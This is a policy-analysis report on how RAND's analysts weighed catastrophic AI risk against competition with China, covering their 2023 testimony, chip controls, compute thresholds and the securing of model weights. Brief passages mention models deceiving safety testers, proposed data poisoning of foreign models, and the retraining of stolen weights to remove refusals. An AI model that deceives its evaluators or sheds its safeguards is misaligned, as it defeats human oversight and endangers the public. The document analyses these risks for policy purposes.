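# Catastrophic AI risk and competition with China in RAND's policy advice

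## RAND, advanced AI and US chip controls: the background

RAND is an American nonprofit research organization that advises governments, mainly the US government, on public policy. Since 2023, several of its analysts have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and, often in the same documents, have urged Washington to stay ahead of China in AI. The measures they backed include limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China and better protection of trained AI models against theft by rivals.

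These two concerns can support opposing policies. Someone who thinks AI might kill a great many people has reason to go slowly and seek agreements with anyone else who could build it, including China, while someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead has reason to hurry and to deny China whatever it needs. Some measures look sensible on either view, such as preventing the theft of dangerous models by Beijing or by terrorist groups. This report therefore examines how RAND's analysts combined the two concerns, and whether each strengthened or weakened the other in their advice.

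### What RAND is

RAND has existed since 1948. Its sponsors include federal agencies, US states and cities, allied governments, foundations and private companies. It also runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that carry out studies for a government sponsor. One serves the Department of Homeland Security and three serve the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now also calls the Department of War. One of those three, Project AIR FORCE, dates from 1946 and is older than RAND itself.

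Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of government contractors, placed RAND 99th, with $262.9 million in revenue from government work, including $171.0 million from defense.

RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics. This is a drawback for speculative subjects, which may not attract a sponsor. RAND takes philanthropic money partly so that its researchers can work on questions too large or too new for a client to pay for. Much of its work on advanced AI falls in this category.

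RAND also says that it does not advocate specific policies. That is true of the institution, but its staff often recommend specific policies under their own names. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, testified to a Senate committee in March 2023 in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, and his colleague Jeff Alstott (2023) testified to one of its subcommittees that September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. A call for tighter export controls in a RAND publication is therefore the advice of the people who wrote it, and others at RAND may disagree.

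### The people and their centers

Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) in Congress's records, he came from the White House, where he had led policy on technology and national security. Before that he was founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. He had both concerns from the start. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), an August profile, lists his first two priorities for the new job as strengthening the competitiveness of democracies and preventing technological disaster. The profile appeared two months before the first US controls on AI chips and almost four months before the release of ChatGPT. Matheny was still in his post when RAND updated its *Leadership*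 page in July 2026.

Alstott's career was similar. He managed research programs at IARPA, then worked at the White House on technology competition and risks. At RAND he was founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a speaker's biography for a Singapore conference on AI, also describes that center's subject as "technology competition and risks". The center no longer exists under that name. RAND's new Center on AI, Security, and Technology builds on its work and that of the Meselson Center. The new center's founding director is Sella Nevo, best known for his work on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND's *Staff* page lists Nevo first among the center's leaders and does not list Alstott among them.

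Lennart Heim supplied much of the analysis of chips and computing power. He worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to *Forecasting Like a Pro*, a RAND interview with him.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd are the names that appear most often in RAND's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks of economic or military importance. Mitre spent more than a decade in senior posts at the Pentagon and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. He ran RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division until January 2026, when he became chief research officer, overseeing RAND's research in the United States (RAND, 2026). In March, RAND named Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, as the division's new head (RAND, 2026). The division includes Nevo's center, a China Research Center and the Center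 for the Geopolitics of AGI, which Predd directs.

Predd's center grew out of an initiative that RAND launched in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd say the initiative's central question is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. They do not predict whether or when that will happen, but they treat it as a technically credible possibility because a country that assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready if it were proved wrong. They also write that debate and disagreement fuel the initiative, which is another reason not to read any one paper as the center's settled view. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, the center has also run hundreds of simulations in which officials, executives and academics work through a crisis caused by advanced AI.

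### Who pays for the work on AGI

The center's publications name their funders. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a game-theory study, reports that its funding came from RAND's operating income and from gifts made or recommended by DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy. It also states that "RAND donors and grantors have no influence over research findings or recommendations."

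Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advised it on where to give, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* notes. Longview and Founders Pledge help wealthy people give money away. All four have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. By July 2026 RAND was thanking a longer list of supporters of the whole division, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded AI risk research for many years.

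RAND's assurance covers its findings and recommendations but not its choice of research questions, in which RAND concedes that grantmakers have a say. A donor worried about AI catastrophe can therefore get more research on the subject without influencing any conclusions, and the Pentagon can do the same for China. This seems a more realistic concern than a donor pressuring an author. The disclosures offer no evidence of such pressure, though they would be unlikely to reveal it.

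Philanthropists concerned about catastrophic AI risk, and not only the Pentagon, have funded RAND's work on China. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records that Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million in May 2025, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. He put parts of it toward a training program in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, and a new research center for China studies.

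### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance that AI leads to mass harm. RAND's authors describe several ways this could happen, and Abraham and colleagues name the main ones when discussing the perceived dangers of rushing toward AGI.

One is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do great damage. The usual worry is a person with no special training who gets enough help from an AI system to make a weapon of mass destruction. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people cannot correct it or shut it down. The third is war between great powers. Here the AI may work exactly as designed. One state comes to believe that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a crisis follows that neither manages to contain. (Mitre and Predd's own list of AGI's national security problems has five entries and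 cuts the ground differently.)

Competition with China affects each of these risks differently. Misuse becomes more likely as more people gain access to dangerous systems, so restricting who can get chips and models could reduce it. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers work, and a race leaves them less time for care. Abraham and colleagues include this tradeoff in their model, which defines accelerating as moving faster by giving risk mitigation a lower priority. Rivalry is also part of the cause of war. A person who cares only about preventing catastrophe might therefore favor one anti-China measure and oppose another, depending on which risk seems most likely.

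The case for competition depends on a first-mover advantage, meaning whatever a country gains by reaching AGI before its rival. Abraham and colleagues mention influence over technical standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military strength. An American lead over China can mean that American companies have the best models, that the United States has the most computing capacity, or that American firms and agencies use AI most widely. A country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another, so a policy that protects one kind of lead may do little for the others.

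### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Computing power, or compute, depends on the number and quality of chips, and it is the part of the American lead that Washington has tried hardest to protect. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began to require a license for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making advanced chips. The rule applied to chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Officials justified it chiefly by China's military modernization, so it is often misunderstood as being aimed at the chips inside weapons. Heim explained in an interview *on the compute governance era and what has to come after* that the chip in a tank or a rocket is closer to the one in a washing machine, and that the controls are about chips for the data centers that train AI.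 Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions that kept most of the processing speed but exchanged data slowly enough to fall outside the rule. To restrict these versions too, the department dropped the data-exchange threshold on October 17, 2023, and judged chips by their total processing performance and by how much of it they fit into a given area. It also extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Washington has since both tightened and loosened the rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), new licensing in January 2026 made it possible again to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

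### A four-way test

A recommendation about AI can stand in one of four relations to the two concerns. The examples are invented.

- Both concerns support it. Example: AI companies vet everyone who could copy a model capable of designing pathogens, which hinders terrorists and Chinese spies alike.
- Both concerns support it but want it designed differently. Example: Washington opens a national laboratory for testing AI, and the people worried about China want to keep all its results secret while the people worried about catastrophe want to share the safety results with Beijing.
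- One concern argues against it. Example: Congress offers $10 billion to the first American company to build AGI, which might win the race and would also reward companies for skipping safety tests.
- Only one concern bears on it. Example: hospitals stockpile masks in case somebody releases an engineered virus, with no effect on who leads in AI.

We can sort a real recommendation by asking whether its author would still want it, in the same form, if China had no AI industry, and whether they would still want it if AI could never cause a catastrophe. The author's stated reasons are only a rough guide, because anyone addressing Congress has cause to mention every argument that might win a vote.

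Some measures will still be hard to classify. A strict chip embargo might keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading but also convince Chinese leaders that they must act before they fall too far behind. The embargo would then lower the risk of a catastrophe through misuse while raising the risk of one through war. Such a measure belongs in the third group, with a note of which catastrophic risk counts against it.

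How an analyst classifies a proposal also depends on which kind of lead they think counts. A six-month delay for safety testing before a company may release a new model reduces the US lead in deployed models but does not affect the country's stock of chips. An analyst who thinks the lead in compute is the one that counts can accept the delay quite easily. One who thinks China would use those six months to pull ahead in models will see a conflict between the two concerns and classify the proposal differently.

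## What RAND's leaders told Congress in 2023

Matheny gave prepared statements on AI to three congressional panels between March and June 2023, and Alstott gave one that September. All four are short and consist mostly of numbered lists of steps the government could take. The lists share many items, sometimes word for word, so comparing them readily shows what each man added or left out for a particular audience.

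Matheny testified before the Senate homeland security committee on March 8, the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee on April 19, and the House science committee on June 22. Alstott testified before a subcommittee of the Senate homeland security committee on September 19. The table covers only their prepared statements, not their answers to questions.

| | March 8 (Matheny) | April 19 (Matheny) | June 22 (Matheny) | September 19 (Alstott) |
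|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: cyber weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm: biological weapons | Yes | No | No | Yes, at length |
| Harm: disinformation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harm: nuclear weapons | No | No | No | Yes |
| Harm: accidents or unsafe behavior | In passing | No | Yes, as a threat to the US lead | Yes |
| Harm: loss of control | No | No | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| China: aims to lead in AI by 2030 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
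| China: pursuing military AI | Yes, with Russia | Yes, with Russia | No | No |
| China: US should talk to its rivals | No | No | No | Yes, without naming China |
| Measure: chip export controls | No | Yes | No | No |
| Measure: reporting of large computing projects | Consider tracking hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure: customer checks before large training runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure: protection against model theft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
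| Measure: safety testing | Safety requirements in federal purchases | Research on methods | Before training and before release | Independent, with power to hold a model back |
| Measure: research on controls built into chips | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure: more intelligence on foreign AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Measure: biosecurity | More spending | No | No | Checks on gene synthesis |

Every list from April onward includes three measures: companies would report their largest computing projects to the government, cloud providers would check who their customers were before letting them train a large model, and developers would protect their models against theft. All three make sense whether one worries about Beijing or about terrorists.

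RAND's leaders proposed stronger legal backing for these measures as the year went on. In his April statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) relied on Pentagon contracts and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. In June he proposed extending the contract terms to the whole federal government. By September, Alstott wanted outright requirements for anyone who ran a large enough cluster of chips or trained a large enough model.

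Chip export controls appear only in the April testimony, where Matheny asked the Pentagon to help ensure "strong export controls" on leading-edge AI chips and the equipment for making them. He did not ask for a complete embargo, and he wanted Washington to license harmless uses of chips that could be slowed down remotely if necessary.

### The dangers they named

Both men talked mostly about weapons. In his March statement, published by RAND, Matheny warned that the country was unprepared for AI that could help develop new cyber weapons, spread disinformation on a large scale or design advanced biological weapons. His April statement mentioned only cyber weapons. But when Senator Eric Schmitt asked the witnesses what kept them up at night, Matheny named the use of AI to develop both cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses", according to the transcript, the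 Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Alstott went further, writing that existing models could already help people outside any government plan and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He expected that, without safeguards, better models would make such attacks easier until one person acting alone could kill millions.

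This was a strong claim for September 2023, and RAND had not finished testing it. Alstott told Senator Maggie Hassan that RAND was comparing how quickly teams with and without access to AI could design a biological weapon, but he could not discuss interim results (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Dewey Murdick, who then ran the Georgetown center that Matheny had founded, was skeptical. He told the senators that the information barrier was already extremely low and that other precautions probably deserved higher priority, such as screening DNA sequences, which was also on Alstott's list. When RAND published its results in January 2024, it reported no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams that had used AI and those that had not. This counts against Alstott's claim about existing models but does not settle his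 forecast about later ones.

Loss of control is much harder to find in the testimony. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, came closest in June, when he asked for research on how to design agents that will "persistently follow a set of values in all situations". Agents are AI systems that act on their own toward a goal. His request implies that agents might otherwise abandon those values, but he did not describe what would happen if they did. At the hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte objected that calling software "trustworthy" attributes human qualities to it. According to the published record, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Matheny answered with the examples of seatbelts, antilock brakes and the accident avoidance systems on airplanes. These are good examples of reliability, but unlike agents, they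 have no goals that could change.

Alstott's reference was even briefer. His list of things that capable AI could hasten included "progressively more general intelligence", between nuclear weapons and "other threats not yet conceived". He presumably meant that AI would help people build more capable AI, but he did not explain why this belonged in a list of weapons.

The senators' worry about AI does not explain the caution in RAND's testimony. Hassan opened the September hearing by complaining that Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. Alstott may have thought he did not need to persuade them that loss of control in particular was a risk. He told Romney that no part of the government had clear authority over an AI that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed", a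 description that fits both a model that helps a terrorist and one that acts on its own. He compared the review he wanted to the government's approval of rocket launches, which is mainly about making sure the rocket is pointed away from people's houses.

This framing makes it easier to win support for a testing regime, but the choice of which dangers to name still affects what testers look for. A model that refuses all help with pathogens but deceives testers about its aims might pass a review designed around weapons.

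### Remit or tailoring

Matheny recommended chip controls to the Armed Services subcommittee in April but left them out of his recommendations to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee in June. The simplest explanation is that witnesses give a committee advice it can use. He introduced his March list as actions for national security organizations, including the Department of Homeland Security, and his April list as actions for the Defense Department. In June he said his five recommendations fell "within the jurisdiction of this Committee", which does not cover export controls.

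In the Senate, export controls fall under the Banking Committee rather than the Armed Services Committee, and the Commerce Department administers them. The Pentagon helps review license applications, which gave Matheny a reason, though a fairly weak one, to include the controls in a list for the Pentagon.

Alstott's six recommendations in September did not include export controls, and remit explains that omission even less well. He addressed the recommendations to the whole federal government. Romney had wondered in his opening remarks whether Washington could track powerful chips and restrict where they went. When Romney later asked who should be in charge of AI safeguards, Alstott suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the chip controls, as one possibility.

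The wording of the statements is better evidence of deliberate tailoring. In March and April, Matheny said that the United States led the world in AI but that this might change, because China aimed to become the main center of AI innovation by 2030. In June he began the sentence the same way but named an accident at home, instead of China, as the threat to that lead. The committee would have welcomed a warning about China, since its chairman, Frank Lucas, had just warned that the Chinese Communist Party was investing billions in AI. Matheny also gave nearly identical measures a new purpose. In April, customer checks and protection against theft were meant to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors", and in June to prevent "intentional or accidental misuse".

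So the remits probably explain much of what went on each list, while Matheny chose his arguments to suit his audience. His priorities may also have changed between April and June, but not by much, since he kept so many of the same proposals. None of this was dishonest, and the four statements don't contradict one another.

A House member who heard only the June statement could reasonably have concluded that AI policy was a matter of product safety, while a senator who heard only the April one could have concluded that it was mostly about keeping technology from adversaries. Neither had to consider what to do when the two aims conflict.

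### The April exchange on a pause

Senator Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, directly raised a conflict between limiting AI risk and staying ahead of other countries. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The proposed pause would include all the key developers, and outsiders would be able to verify it. Rounds thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead". He asked the witnesses whether other countries would ever agree to stop, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while they carried on.

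According to Senate Armed Services Committee records, Matheny doubted a pause for several reasons. He called negotiating a verifiable international pause "close to impossible", and he was unsure how the United States would use a pause or whether it would help democracies set the norms for AI. He thought Washington was taking appropriate first steps toward governing AI, since the October 2022 chip controls and the later controls on chipmaking equipment could at least delay China's access to high-performance computing. He wanted democracies to keep the lead, and said guardrails were an important part of keeping it because allies were looking to Washington for guidance and would be drawn to a country they associated with safety.

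The two other witnesses were more dismissive of a pause. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a defense software company, asked what would be different in five months and 29 days, other than having ceded the advantage to the adversary. Josh Lospinoso of Shift5, which makes cybersecurity products for weapons systems, called a pause impracticable and expected adversaries to ignore it. Matheny reached the same conclusion, mainly because of the difficulty of enforcement. He did not say a pause would be undesirable if everyone could be held to it.

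He was not against slowing developers down by other means either. Earlier in the hearing he had told the chairman, Joe Manchin, that the country needed a licensing regime that would let the government forbid companies to share sufficiently large and capable models freely around the world, and demand guarantees of security before companies deployed such models. A company waiting for a license would also be pausing, at least with that model.

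In his answer to Schmitt, Matheny then volunteered what he called the strongest argument for a pause, that "our own labs need to get their cybersecurity together", so that adversaries would be less likely to steal the models those labs were building. His objection to the open letter does not apply to this argument, because a pause for security reasons could be limited to American labs. It would not need China's consent, and American inspectors could check it.

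The remaining objection to a pause is that American labs would lose time while Chinese labs kept working. How much that matters depends on how easily China could steal American models. If Chinese spies could copy any model within weeks of its completion, American progress would also be Chinese progress, and the US lead in models would mean very little until the labs fixed their security. If theft were difficult, a pause would give up more of the US lead and achieve less. Matheny did not recommend a pause on these grounds, and nobody asked him whether he would. The hearing moved on to the Pentagon's data.

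The same answer explains how he could see chip controls as protection against catastrophe. He thought the most likely disaster involved models stolen from the United States or built with American chips and chipmaking equipment. By that reasoning, denying China chips also denies a dangerous actor the means to build such a model. This works reasonably well for a hostile government, but less well for the lone attacker Alstott described, who needs access to a capable model and has no use for a Chinese data center. Export controls would hinder that attacker only if a Chinese developer would otherwise have trained a model and then released it or lost control of it.

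One of Matheny's suggestions is hard to reconcile with the concern about catastrophe. When Senator Gary Peters asked him about investment priorities, he included federal research on how to "break other countries' models" so that the United States could slow their progress. He mentioned data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in a model's training data) and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). A sabotaged model might fail in ways that hurt people outside the country that built it, and a government that discovered the sabotage during a crisis might assume something worse was coming. In the same answer, he asked for research on AI security and safety, which companies were likely to neglect, but he didn't mention any tension between the two proposals. The idea of breaking foreign models does not appear in his June statement or in Alstott's.

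### Whether safety protects the lead

Matheny had already suggested in April that guardrails would help the United States stay ahead, and in June he made this his main argument. He wrote that a major AI accident in the United States "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power. Speaking to the committee, he added that misuse could have the same effect. He also argued that safety could set American AI apart from its competitors, as it had for the country's early aviation, automotive and pharmaceutical industries. Government standards and testing had made those industries' products safer, which led consumers to trust them and helped American companies lead the market.

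If this is right, concerns about catastrophic AI risk and competition with China hardly conflict, and even someone who cares only about beating China should want safety testing. But the argument depends on many assumptions.

The public reaction to an accident would have to hurt the United States more than China. The history of nuclear power partly supports this, since France continued its large reactor program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union turned voters against nuclear power in countries such as Italy. If fear of AI spread between countries in the same way, an American accident might slow everyone and leave the gap between the United States and China about the same. An accident in China could also set back American companies, however carefully they had tested their own models.

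The accident would also have to be the real cause of the setback. American utilities had begun to cancel reactors before Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. The accident then added to the industry's problems. AI companies, by contrast, were attracting heavy investment in 2023, so their industry might recover from a scandal much faster.

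Cars are a weak example of safety as a selling point. American carmakers had led the world for decades before federal safety standards began in the 1960s, so the standards cannot have produced that lead. Drugs and airliners are better examples, because patients and passengers cannot judge the danger themselves and must rely on someone else's testing. The same seems true of AI, which helps explain why companies might need government rules for something that is, in Matheny's words, "good for business". One careless developer could cause an accident that damages the whole industry's reputation, while suffering only part of the harm itself.

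Finally, the precautions have to be cheap enough. Suppose an accident would cost the United States *L* months of its lead, and safety measures reduce the chance of one from *p* to *q* but delay American models by *d* months. On competitive grounds alone, the measures are worthwhile only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *d*.

If an accident would delay American models by three years and safety measures cut its probability from 10% to 5%, the expected benefit is 5% of 36 months, or 1.8 months. A testing program that achieved this by delaying the models three weeks would be worthwhile, but one that delayed them six months would not, even though it also halved the chance of a disaster. These numbers are invented, but whatever numbers are used, the calculation leaves out the people an accident would harm. Someone worried about a pandemic with millions of deaths would accept a far longer delay than someone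 worried about market share, so the argument from competition justifies only a limited amount of safety work.

Alstott made a stronger claim in September. He wrote that oversight would "not come at the cost of U.S. innovation" and would bolster American competitiveness. His best reason was that tests at each stage of development would catch problems while they were still cheap to fix. Yet his proposal would let the government hold back an insufficiently safe model until the developer had dealt with the problem. Using that power would delay products, and the review would be pointless if the government never used it.

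Murdick gave the House committee a different reason for oversight. He said China was a serious competitor but "not 10 feet tall", and that its leaders were restricting large language models because they feared losing control of the models' output. He therefore thought fear of China overtaking the United States should not deter Congress from overseeing the industry. This argument allows for safety measures that have drawbacks, but it depends on how close the competition is, and Murdick's June 2023 judgment of that could not hold indefinitely.

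### The reporting thresholds

In their statements, RAND's leaders offered three measures of size that reporting rules could use to separate large AI projects from ordinary computing: the number of chips in a cluster, calculations used to train a model, and parameters, or weights, in the finished model.

| | Chips in a cluster | Calculations in a training run | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (Matheny) | More than 1,000 | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 100 billion |
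| June (Matheny) | More than 1,000 | More than 10^26 operations | More than 100 billion |
| September (Alstott) | More than 10,000 | More than 10^26 operations | None given |

Matheny gave the training threshold as 10^27 bit operations in April and 10^26 operations in June. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may be 16 bits long. Matheny did not explain his units, but if each bit counts separately, which is roughly how the export rules measure a chip's performance, then 10^27 bit operations come to about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. His April threshold would then be slightly lower than his June one, not ten times higher.

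Alstott's increase from 1,000 chips to 10,000 made the chip threshold more consistent with the threshold of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, while a cluster of 10,000 would need a little over nine months, a plausible length for a very ambitious training run. The 1,000-chip threshold would therefore have required reports from many operators who could not realistically train a model that met the operations threshold.

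The parameter threshold was already outdated. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Alstott did not use the measure at all. The 10^26-operation figure lasted longer, and President Biden's executive order on AI adopted it that October. Alstott described it as several times larger than the figure for any previous AI system, so it was meant to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

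Three years later, a threshold of 10^26 training operations misses many of the models it was meant to catch. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that regulators using only a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

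A user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26. That seems right, since "most" does not mean all, but the threshold is still inadequate. A regulator needs to know about every model that could do serious harm, and that group is no longer limited to the largest models.

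Alstott could have foreseen this. In the same statement, he said more efficient algorithms were helping to drive AI's exponential progress. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer calculations, so any fixed threshold was going to become too high. He and Matheny did offer their figures as examples, and Matheny had told Manchin in April that the rules should consider a model's capability as well as its size. But Alstott's proposal used size to decide which models would get a safety assessment, so a dangerous model below 10^26 would not have been assessed.

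The threshold for clusters has remained more useful than the one for training. A leading developer can train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and stay below the training threshold. But it still owns far more than 10,000 chips, which it needs for experiments and for serving customers, so the government would at least know which developers to examine.

More efficient training also affects the delay that Matheny hoped chip controls would impose on China. Under the assumptions above, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in under five months, so a country does not need as many chips as America has to train one strong model. It would still lack enough chips to run that model widely and to do the many experiments needed to develop the next one. Kaplan described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

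## Security studies: protecting model weights and research know-how

RAND's leaders told Congress that AI developers should protect their models against theft, but their statements were too short to explain how to do this or how much protection would be enough. Matheny and Alstott helped write an interim report on those questions the same year. In May 2024, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, again including Alstott, published the full version, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

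RAND's researchers focused on weights because a thief who has them can skip nearly everything that makes a leading model hard to build. They cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen model, the thief would need only chips to run it and its architecture, or basic design, which the weights might reveal. Running it would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's other ingredients, because they take up terabytes and so are slow to copy out, and because most people who work with a model never need to read them directly.

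### How the authors built the five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts (31, according to their conclusion). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at one. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The study therefore drew on people who knew the companies' defenses, though many of them worked for firms that would have to pay for whatever it recommended.

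With the experts' help, the authors compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, misusing passwords and getting around access controls. Others involve suppliers, eavesdropping, physical entry or the recruitment and coercion of staff, and one category covers weaknesses specific to AI systems. The authors included a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely.

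The experts then rated how feasible each attack method was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an ordinary technology company. Each security level corresponds to one class. The authors assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, then adjusted the levels after more consultation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
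|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but better access) |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

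The scale classifies operations rather than countries, so China could appear in either of the last two rows. The most capable states can mount SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year, but they save their largest efforts for a handful of targets. SL4 might therefore keep out Chinese intelligence while a lab is one target among many, but fail once Beijing makes stealing the lab's model a top priority, which becomes more likely as American models become more valuable.

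Nevo and colleagues recommended eight urgent steps for companies. They asked companies to write a security plan focused on weight theft, gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people access the weights, and harden the software through which people use them. They also recommended programs against insider threats, several layers of defense, outside testers who attack the system as a real adversary would, and confidential computing, which protects data inside the hardware even while a chip is processing it. Most of this would take about a year.

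*Securing AI Model Weights* states, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," and suggests that the necessary measures might take five years, which would have meant 2029 if companies had started at once. SL5 weights would be kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. The weights would have eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. Serving customers safely would require new hardware, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

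The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The five-year figure is therefore a rough guess about a goal the experts disagreed on.

They also argued about whether to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 kilobytes a second, a terabyte would take about three years to leak out. But a service that sends text to a million people at once, at 400 bytes a second each, sends out a terabyte about every 40 minutes. (The numbers are invented.) A limit loose enough for the whole service would barely slow a thief, so the idea works only if engineers can set a much tighter limit on each machine.

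### Why both concerns favor protecting weights

If China stole a model's weights, it would gain what an American company had paid to develop, and the company could no longer enforce its safeguards. A developer can watch for suspicious use and close accounts when people use the model through its service. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and nobody can recall the copy. Nevo and colleagues warned that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model.

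This measure belongs in the first group of the four-way test, at least at the lower levels. Criminals and terrorists could steal a dangerous model even if China had no AI industry, and the weights would still be an expensive trade secret if AI could never cause a catastrophe.

The authors gave misuse more weight than rivalry. They began with the commercial motive of protecting intellectual property, then added "the security and interests of the broader public", giving cyberattacks and biotechnology as examples of risk. They treated competitiveness mainly as one factor in choosing a security level. In the main chapters, they mentioned China only once, citing an FBI director's suggestion that it has more than 175,000 hackers, and did not argue that the United States must stay ahead.

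The security studies often referred to national security, a phrase that covers both catastrophic AI risk and competition with China. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo said he thought it plausible that AI models would matter greatly for national security within two years. The article's example was help with biological weapons, but a member of Congress who read the same phrase might well have thought of China.

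People with very different fears were willing to help with the project. The acknowledgments list Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping AI under human control, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. They also list Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger, who had both held senior White House posts in cybersecurity. Not everyone consulted endorsed every recommendation.

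The two concerns may still call for different levels of security. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for dangerous models, Google argues that the people who would gain most from AI help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons have few or moderate resources, so they are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. It therefore recommends SL2 with some additions for models that could give such help. On this reasoning, only the fear of states, not of terrorism, justifies security as high as SL4 or SL5.

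But terrorists could also get a model that a criminal group or foreign agency had stolen and then sold, published or lost. Security against misuse should therefore be designed to stop the most capable thief who might pass the model on. This makes the case for SL3 or higher stronger than Google's argument suggests.

### Where the two concerns want different things

Nevo and colleagues leave models with published weights out of their scale, because there is no point in guarding one copy of a model anyone can download. They add only that developers should consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Someone worried about misuse would go further and say that developers should not publish any model dangerous enough to need SL3.

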